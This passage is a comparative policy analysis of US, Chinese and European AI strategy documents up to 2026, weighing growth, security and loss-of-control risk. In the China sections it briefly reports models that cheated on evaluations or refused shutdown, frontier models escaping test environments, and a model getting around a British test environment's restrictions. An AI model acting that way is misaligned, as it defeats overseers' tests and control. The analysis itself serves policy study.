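Readers disagreed about the memorandum's emphasis. Castro (2024) writes in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* that it showed the Biden administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as "cautious governance first".

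### Revocation and the race

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Its policy, in the text reprinted by the Benton Institute, is to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. The wording of the 2019 policy was almost identical, but it used "leadership position" instead of "dominance". The only hazard mentioned in the new order is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Experts told Government Technology that they expected the new administration to do less about discrimination and more about the workforce and cybersecurity.

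The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance, in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. It calls for less regulation, more data centres and wider exports of American AI. The related export order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), is meant both to keep America in the lead in frontier AI and to have American technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. That order, which Ballotpedia also reprints, begins by describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance". The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from December, calls Biden's approach an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

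The Action Plan's later pages warn that frontier models may soon create new national security risks through cyberattacks and through biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The plan calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for such risks with their developers. It says institutions that receive federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also recommends research on interpretability and control, because developers poorly understand how frontier systems work inside and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. This makes control a condition for using AI more widely.

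### The 2026 directives

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted its own AI strategy in January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Few American documents come closer to openly ranking two dangers. But his statement is about military adoption, and "alignment" there could mean anything from a chatbot's wrong answers to a system that resists its operators.

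In June Trump signed two directives within three days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, begins by attributing American leadership to talent, innovation and a refusal to over-regulate. Nearly all of its tasks concern cyberattacks. It directs the National Security Agency to run a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or permit. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The postponement suggests that even this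 voluntary scheme had opponents inside the administration.

The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's NSM-25. Trump's stated aim was "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The first of the memorandum's four pillars is faster adoption. Agencies have 90 days to plan for more computing power and 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that national security staff can quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors.

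Trump's NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must prioritise research on these properties. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a researcher worried about loss of control would also want. But the strictest provisions protect commanders' control over AI from vendors and enemies more than they protect human control from AI itself. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

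The intelligence agencies' annual public threat assessment to Congress adds little on this point because it deals mainly with dangers from abroad. NSPM-11 likewise directs the agencies to concentrate on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness.

Analysts again disagreed about the direction of US policy. Small Wars Journal described a decisive shift to "speed of adoption first", while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two June directives. They differed mostly because Small Wars Journal compared NSPM-11 with Biden's 2024 memorandum, whereas Klare compared the June directives with the free hand that companies had enjoyed since January 2025. In China, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) described a shift from deregulating industry to integrating it with national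 security. A rival that reads the documents this way would not take the new checks as a sign that Washington wants to slow down.

| Document | First-named goal | Risks it lists | Loss of control | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Executive Order 13859 (2019) | Economic growth, then AI leadership | Rivals acquiring technology, attacks on AI systems, lost privacy and trust | Absent | Prioritise research, open federal data, protect the US advantage |
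| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, final report (2021) | Readiness to defend and compete | A committed competitor, AI-enabled threats, autonomous weapons | Only as unreliable military systems | None (recommendations) |
| Sullivan, speech (2022) | An edge in science and technology | Theft, hostile investment, a rival overtaking | Absent | None |
| White House, Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Safe and secure AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, discrimination, job losses | In a definition and in early safety tests | Mandatory company reports, test guidelines |
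| White House, NSM-25 (2024) | Leading the development of safe AI | Losing ground to rivals, misuse, accidents | As "system autonomy" in voluntary tests | Talent, data centres, counter-espionage, voluntary testing |
| White House, Executive Order 14179 (2025) | AI leadership and dominance | Ideological bias | Absent | Write an action plan |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Winning the race for dominance | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons | As an obstacle to defence use | Deregulate, build data centres, test models, screen DNA orders |
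| Department of War strategy (2026) | Military AI dominance | Moving too slowly | As "imperfect alignment", a risk to accept | Field new models within 30 days |
| White House, Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Continued AI leadership | Cyberattacks, theft of technology | Absent | Cyber benchmark, voluntary early access |
| White House, NSPM-11 (2026) | Faster adoption and a lasting advantage | Dependence on vendors, adversaries' attacks, unlawful surveillance | As "controllability", a design requirement | Faster purchasing, more computing, test methods |

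### Did Biden re-rank the outcomes?

One interpretation of this record is that every president put American leadership first and only the weight given to risk changed. The other is that Biden put safety above leadership in 2023 and 2024, and Trump reversed that order in 2025.

The best evidence for a reversal is that the government stopped compelling companies to share test results. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their most dangerous test results, despite opposition from people who wanted no federal rules. Trump removed that requirement on his first day, and when he wanted early access to models in 2026, he asked companies to volunteer. The change from "safe and secure" as the first principle to "dominance" as the stated policy is also hard to dismiss as a difference in wording.

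Yet the documents differ partly because they serve different purposes, so a fair test compares documents of the same kind. Executive Order 14110 is a government-wide order that covers consumers, workers and civil rights. Biden left military and intelligence uses largely to NSM-25. That memorandum, issued a year later, includes leadership in its first objective.

Biden and Trump each issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25 and NSPM-11 respectively. Both called for faster use of frontier models, more computing power and protection from foreign spies. Biden's memorandum also has an objective on international governance, while Trump's has only an instruction to work with allies against foreign AI threats. Both presidents ordered testing of models, mainly to find out whether they were dangerous in Biden's case, and whether they were secure and fit for the mission in Trump's.

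The two orders on frontier models, Biden's 14110 and Trump's 14409, differ more. Biden's order made reporting compulsory above a fixed amount of computing power, and the reporting covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Trump's order covers only cyber abilities, uses a classified threshold and relies on voluntary participation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. It also finds that Trump's order broadly continues a federal approach built on voluntary tests and partnerships with companies. Pre-release testing was also voluntary under Biden's order.

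None of these documents, from either of Trump's terms or from Biden's, directs agencies to slow the development of frontier AI, cap computing power, or prepare an offer of mutual limits to China. Neither president set out a ranking that put mutual restraint above an American lead. The record therefore suggests that the US ranking of the four outcomes stayed the same across administrations. Biden was willing to accept more caution while the United States led, and Trump partly reversed that change.

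This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no one had made a workable offer of mutual limits when officials wrote the documents. Strategy documents also do not predict diplomacy well. Neither of the June 2026 directives proposes talks with Beijing on AI risk, but Washington opened such talks within months.

### What survived 2025

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order removed less than its language implies. The government continued to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, though through a renamed institute and with a narrower purpose. The Action Plan kept biosecurity as a concern and attached a condition to federal research money, which is more binding than Biden's voluntary model tests. Cyber risk grew in importance and eventually got its own executive order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in that order resemble tasks in the one Trump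 had rescinded.

Other items disappeared, including discrimination, workers' rights, the mandatory reports, the self-replication tests and the promise to work with competitors on safety. Biology is also missing from both June 2026 directives, though that may reflect their subjects, cyber defence and military adoption, more than a loss of interest.

Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. In the same analysis, the Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration did this while disclaiming any licensing power, which shows that it is more worried about the risk from such models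 than its strategy documents suggest.

### Changed values or changed beliefs?

A president may drop a risk from a strategy document because he thinks it is unlikely or because he does not mind the outcome. New evidence could lead officials to restore the risk in the first case but not in the second, so the two cases call for different forecasts.

On discrimination, the change seems to reflect different values rather than different estimates of how likely a harm is. Biden treated biased AI as a threat to civil rights, while Trump's order treats attempts to engineer social outcomes into AI as the threat.

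Trump's policy on cyber attacks changed between 2025 and 2026. His first AI order of 2025 does not mention cyber risk, his Action Plan lists it among risks that might arise soon, and by June 2026 he had agreed to the kind of government access to unreleased models that his allies had recently criticised as bureaucracy. Judging by the wording, his commitment to American dominance had not weakened. The simplest explanation is that models had become visibly better at hacking and officials now thought the danger was greater. Political pressure could also explain the change, and the draft shelved in May shows how close the decision was.

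The record on loss of control is ambiguous. The evidence was thin even in 2023. In a CNAS (2023) commentary, Paul Scharre called all three dangers in Biden's definition "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of the relevant abilities in the best models of the day. An official who found the same evidence unconvincing in 2025 could drop the danger without valuing human control any less. Another possibility is that officials regarded control as an engineering matter, which would explain why the word still appears in NSPM-11 as a design requirement. A third is that the idea had become associated with Biden.

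A government can delete a danger from its strategy without changing how it ranks outcomes. In the invented example used earlier, government A raced when it put the danger at 2% and switched to restraint at 3%. If its estimate fell to 1% instead, its officials might well drop the danger from their next strategy, but it would still race. A ranking close to the threshold can also flip after a change in the estimate too small to show in any text.

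## China's plans and leaders' statements on control, growth and risk

One party governs China, and its officials usually add to earlier AI documents instead of revoking them as Trump did, so changes in priorities appear mainly in the additions. The documents also differ in authority. The Communist Party's Central Committee sets the general line in its decisions and in its recommendations for each five-year plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that line into national plans. Regulators write binding rules for companies, and expert committees write voluntary technical frameworks. A warning about catastrophe in a technical framework therefore commits the government to less than the same warning in a binding rule.

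### Growth gets the numbers

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017, called AI a new focus of international competition. It set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2030 goal covers both China's position relative to other countries and economic growth.

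The State Council's 2017 AI plan also presents AI as a way to strengthen regime security. The State Council expected AI to help officials follow shifts in public thinking and mood, and called its role in keeping society stable irreplaceable. The risks it listed were lost jobs, damage to law and ethics, invasions of privacy and strain on the norms of international relations. It wanted China to have its first AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety, by 2025. It did not describe AI systems escaping human control, but few governments did in 2017.

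The Central Committee's decision of July 2024, adopted at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, mentions AI in three places. The part on the economy lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote. In the part on culture, the Committee asked for better management of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in the same paragraph as the Party's guidance of news and online opinion. In the part on national security, it ordered a system of AI safety oversight, in a paragraph that also covers industrial accidents, food, medicines and biological hazards. The Committee did not rank growth, regime security and public danger against one another.

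In August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It aimed for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A paragraph on safety near the end of the document deals with opaque models, false outputs and discrimination. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, called AI Plus a "development flywheel" in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. It argued that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside it.

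The Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, tell officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, followed by a sentence on AI governance. The Committee also listed AI, alongside biology, nuclear technology and space, among the new fields in which China must strengthen its national security. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a US House committee in April, pointed to two other priorities in the plan: "embodied" AI, such as robots, and a call for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially on semiconductors.

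These plans give figures for growth and catching up, but at most a date for safety. That is a reasonable guide to what a provincial official or a company will work on first. Like the American documents, though, the plans show little about how the government would respond to an offer of mutual restraint.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security are all *anquan*. So "AI *anquan*" can cover a model that helps someone make a poison, a data leak, a chatbot that criticises the Party, a foreign government that cuts off chip supplies, or an agent that ignores its instructions.

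Translators have to choose. Their choices are easy to follow in the keynote that Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, because the official English exists beside the Chinese. Xi (2026), in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"), used *anquan* in each of these phrases:

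| Chinese | Word for word | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | how is *anquan* to be ensured | "How to ensure security" |
| 确保安全可控 | ensure *anquan* and controllability | "secure and controllable" |
| 筑牢安全底线 | build a firm *anquan* bottom line | "strengthen the line of security" |
| 发展和安全并重 | development and *anquan* carry equal weight | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
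| 安全、可靠、可控 | *anquan*, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |

The fourth phrase matters most for a preference ranking. In Chinese, Xi gave development and *anquan* equal weight. The English version has him stressing safety and security without balancing them against development, which makes him sound more cautious than he did to the audience in the hall. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that two months later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and security. Even accurately translated, Xi's phrase does little to establish a ranking, because giving two goals equal weight doesn't show which one a government would sacrifice for the other.

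"Controllable" (*kekong*) is also ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that control can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The closest Chinese term to "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Counting every mention of AI *anquan* as worry about catastrophe would overestimate that worry, but some of the passages do mention *shikong*, so they can't all be dismissed as censorship.

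### Political control and the payoffs

Binding AI rules covered the political meaning of *anquan* before its other meanings. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values", the Party's twelve official values, which range from prosperity to friendliness. Their systems must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the national image. Services that can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

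The regulators had published a stricter draft in April 2023. It made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final version requires companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, drops the three-month deadline, and exempts systems not offered to the public in China. It keeps the duty to uphold core socialist values. The regulators thus relaxed rules that raised companies' costs or slowed them down, but kept the political requirements. Because those requirements still delay launches and add testing, the rules are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than leaders' speeches.

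Beijing has since extended this kind of control to companion chatbots and other human-like AI services, under rules that took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published for comment in December 2025 again banned content that endangers national security. It also called for companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user talked of suicide. Much of this is ordinary consumer protection, so it is hard to say how much of the rules' burden Beijing accepts for the Party's sake.

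China's strict rules on chatbots do not show that it would also accept limits on frontier AI. The invented Stag Hunt values in the first section were 70 for mutual restraint, 60 for a unilateral lead, 30 for an open race and 0 for trailing. Suppose that controlling what chatbots tell citizens is worth another 20 to the Party, whatever Washington does. The values become 90, 80, 50 and 20, but their order is the same, and Beijing should still hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that Washington will. A government with any of the four orderings would gain from censoring chatbots, so the censorship does not reveal which one Beijing has.

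Regime security changes the game only when it makes some outcomes better or worse than others:

- A verified agreement might bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. If the Party counts that intrusion as a loss of 15, mutual restraint falls from 70 to 55, below the unilateral lead, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The Party bases part of its authority on rising living standards. If the extra growth from pressing ahead is worth 15 more, the unilateral lead rises to 75 and the open race to 45, which also produces a Prisoner's Dilemma.
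- An AI system that nobody controlled would threaten the Party's rule along with everything else. If that fear takes 15 off both outcomes in which China presses ahead, they fall to 45 and 15, and Beijing should hold back once it is 37.5% sure of Washington.

Concern for the Party's survival can therefore make Beijing either more or less willing to accept mutual restraint, depending on whether officials see foreign inspectors, slow growth or the technology itself as the greatest threat.

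### Loss of control enters the frameworks

Chinese officials began to describe that last threat in a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, released it in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The introduction, translated in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European standards office in China, presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed to other countries in 2023. The framework therefore had a diplomatic purpose as well as a domestic one from the start. It is non-binding guidance, and *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the private sector and not to the government.

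According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, this was the first Chinese framework of its kind with an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. This is a weak statement of belief, because a government can concede that something is possible and still consider it far too unlikely to affect any decision.

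Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, adds the risk that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. It also adds a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle is meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) finds growing concern in the second version about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The framework still officially aims to advance safety cooperation through multilateral bodies, as reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

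The committee released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, days before Xi met President Trump. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the framework's guiding principle as strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is *anquan* and controllable. Xi had used the same words to introduce his point on risk in Shanghai two months earlier. The framework seems to have influenced Xi in turn. He had distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks of AI, and the framework's second version already sorted dangers into risks inherent in the technology, risks in its use and risks that follow from its use.

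*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, compares the third version with American proposals. The Chinese text covers the catastrophic risks that worry Americans and discusses models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down. It also lists illegal information that threatens ideological security, and "cognitive warfare", or attempts to manipulate how people think. One clause classifies supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. The article concludes that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, whereas Chinese officials worry about it escaping the order of state and society and count American export controls among the causes.

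The frameworks are weak evidence of how much Beijing fears a catastrophe. They cover self-replicating AI, ideology and chip supplies together, so each ministry can sign them for its own reasons.

Some of the language has moved into more practical documents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning ministry and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The policy listed "operational loss of control" as a risk beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. In that context the phrase probably describes a malfunction that engineers can fix, much as "controllability" does in Trump's NSPM-11, rather than a contest between AI and humanity.

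Officials may be taking the wider danger more seriously as incidents accumulate. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* quotes Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, who called on 1 September for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. China has started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

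### What Ding and Xi said

The best-known English collection of Chinese leaders' statements on AI risk is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo presents the statements as proof that China wants to coordinate. It is useful, but it selects statements that support MIRI's case and mixes those of ministers with those of academics who do not speak for the government. It also contains at least one error, dating China's AI safety body to June 2025 instead of February.

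At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science and technology, warned that the world would see a "gray rhino" if countries continued their "reckless competition" over AI. The phrase means a large, obvious danger that nobody acts on, and Chinese leaders have used it for years, notably about financial debt. Ding proposed robust rules negotiated under the United Nations.

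Ding's warning comes closer to mutual restraint than anything in the plans, because he identified the race itself as the danger. An official with Stag Hunt or Prisoner's Dilemma preferences could have given this warning sincerely. But an official who only wanted the United States to slow down would have said the same thing, and China was behind the United States in January 2025. Ding was also addressing foreign executives and politicians, and he did not offer any limits on China's side.

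Xi's 2026 speech is stronger evidence because of his rank and because he said in his closing remarks that measures were needed to guard against *shikong* (loss of control). Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, although in January he had raised the danger for future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, observes that leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks on AI or mention it briefly among other topics.

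MIRI quotes Xi as saying that, with AI advancing so fast, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the omitted part, Xi also said that AI should develop for the good of humanity and, in the Chinese, that officials must judge precisely how far regulation should go, a warning against too much regulation as well as too little. The Chinese wording also differs in that Xi took AI's speed for granted and said that the faster it develops, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve.

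The context changes the meaning of a second passage in the memo. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. In his next sentence, which MIRI leaves out, he asked countries to oppose those who stretch the concept of national security and put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials regularly make that complaint about American export controls, so Xi's paragraph on risk contains both a safety policy and an objection to the measures that keep China behind.

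Xi spoke first about development and open cooperation, then risk, then respect for different civilisations, and finally global governance. He did not propose slowing AI down in the speech. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had used a similar image to warn that AI could become a "runaway wild horse", and said that people must be able to press a stop button. Xi also reported that China's core "smart economy" industries had passed 1 trillion yuan. The State Council had set the same figure as its 2030 target for the core AI industry, though the two categories may not match exactly.

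### Does Beijing want general AI?

Some analysts think these texts mostly describe an economic project. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and that they do not aim to achieve artificial general intelligence. He said China is running several races at once, in efficient models, in adoption, and in robots and other physical uses. The official plans fit his account well, since AI Plus sets targets for how many people use AI but none for how capable it becomes.

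If Chan is right and Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its factories, it might lose little by reaching AGI second. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the gain from accelerating alone was 12 when reaching AGI first was worth 100 and reaching it second was worth 40. If second place is worth 90, the gain falls to 2, and a much smaller risk of catastrophe is enough to make restraint the better choice. Beijing might then accept a cap on the largest training runs if the cap did not restrict applications.

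China may be concentrating on applications because it has no better option. Chan attributes the focus partly to a shortage of advanced chips and capital, as well as to Beijing's priorities. The focus therefore does not show whether Beijing would join a race to AGI if it had enough computing power. Beijing is also working hard to become self-sufficient in semiconductors, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. The desire for technological sovereignty is enough to explain that effort, because American controls showed Beijing how exposed it was, but plentiful Chinese chips would also make an AGI race possible. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already talk about reaching AGI, and they could draw the country into the race without a decision by the Party.

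### Is the concern about catastrophe real?

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It traces the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to a small group of scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It brings together universities, state research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, and its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

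The association launched in February 2025 beside an international AI summit in Paris, and its main function is to represent China abroad. At the time of the study it did not test frontier models, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members do, checking both for political content that might harm the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, so the same laboratories test for both senses of *anquan*. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supports the association mainly to take part in global discussions. They believe that the experts' fear of catastrophe is genuine and that Chinese leaders have shown some concern too, but that the leaders' immediate priority is growth.

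This is the best-supported account of the position in mid-2025, since it rests on interviews as well as texts. Some later evidence suggests stronger official concern, including version 2.0 of the framework, the policy on agents and Xi's reference to *shikong*. Discussion of catastrophe has also reached Party institutions. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, proposed safety limits designed around an AI "Chernobyl accident" while he was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The article's publication suggests that the subject is acceptable there, though a student's article is not policy.

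The experts could change Beijing's ranking by persuading leaders that the danger is larger than they thought. Beijing could then come to prefer restraint without valuing growth or the Party's security any less. Singer and colleagues saw signs in one of Xi's 2025 speeches that the experts may already have influenced him.

### Safety as diplomacy

The most sceptical analysts see the safety language mainly as a way to win friends. DW, the German broadcaster, reported Xi's Shanghai speech as a call for equal access to AI in which he warned against new "historical injustices" to developing countries. His specific promises support the sceptics' interpretation. He offered 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. He also celebrated the new Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.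 He did not promise any tests, limits or inspections of Chinese frontier models.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that such offers are aimed at governments without frontier laboratories. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks popular, free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Talking about safety makes those models easier to promote, whether or not officials fear a catastrophe.

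Beijing has also used the language of human control to justify policies with a clear commercial or strategic purpose. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including models above certain thresholds. A spokesperson said the aims were to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the ministry would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and offer easy licences for other open-source exports. Because those are the models a terrorist or criminal could download most easily, the draft does more to protect proprietary Chinese technology from foreign competitors than to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)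 notes that Beijing has recently used the same export list for rare earths and battery materials, where Chinese dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

Diplomacy does not fully explain Chinese leaders' language on AI safety. Xi had asked the Politburo for AI laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, in terms close to those he used in Shanghai, and the Politburo did not need reassurance about Chinese exports. The policy on agents also imposes work on Chinese companies that a purely diplomatic campaign would not require. But officials who use safety language at home have not adopted the idea of slowing AI development. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Global Times, a Party newspaper, denounced the call as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported. The same week, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced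 American models threatened China's critical infrastructure and called for strengthening China's own AI security.

China's safety talk became more prominent as Chinese models improved, and Xi first spoke of AI escaping control in the month when Moonshot released a model that alarmed American policymakers. This timing also counts against a simple version of the diplomatic account, in which safety talk is only a laggard's tactic and should have faded as the models improved. Lu offers two explanations for the change. One is that Chinese leaders used to treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem because their own models lagged, and may now see the danger as more immediate. The other is that a country near the front needs foreign customers to believe that it shares their concerns. The first would mean that Beijing now sees a higher risk and therefore more value in mutual restraint,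 while the second would not change its ranking.

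## European strategies on safety, competitiveness and sovereignty

Officials in Brussels, London and Paris write their AI strategies expecting that others will build the best systems. In 2025, American developers produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese developers 35, and European developers, including those in the United Kingdom, two. These counts come from a plan for industrial AI that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy, delivered on 30 November 2026, as TRT Haber reported in *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. European governments therefore can't choose to take the lead alone, and if they hold back, the United States and China will keep racing without them.

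Several bodies also shape the strategies of the European Union (EU). The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, amend and adopt them. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and makes its own AI policy.

### What Brussels puts first

The EU adopted the AI Act, its main AI law, in 2024. Article 1 lists the Act's purposes in this order: a well-functioning internal market, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The order is weak evidence of lawmakers' priorities, because the EU treaties let them harmonise rules for the single market, which gave them a legal reason to put the market first whatever worried them most.

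The Act mentions loss of control in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. It places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Recital 110 lists the systemic risks of these models. The list includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves. The EU recognised loss of control as a danger in a legal text before China's standards committee wrote about it, though as one risk among many.

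Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, shifted the emphasis to growth in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He set three priorities: closing the innovation gap with the United States and China, cutting carbon emissions without losing industry, and reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. He called slow growth an existential danger because it would leave Europe unable to pay for its social model, and he counted the EU's digital rules among the obstacles to growth.

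The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) opens by committing the EU to becoming a global leader in AI, and the following paragraph mentions competitiveness before democratic values. The Commission planned up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, to help Europe compete and keep its "strategic autonomy". It described the AI Act as a way to create a working single market, and the safety and quality of European AI as "a selling point for European providers".

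In the pages on gigafactories, the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. It treated AGI as something Europe needed more chips and capital to reach, and did not mention there that people might lose control of it. Those pages alone make the EU look like a late entrant in the race. Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan* describes the plan more cautiously, as a strategic shift that put industrial competitiveness alongside regulation.

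### Why the high-risk rules were late

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main change concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (hiring, education, credit, policing) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
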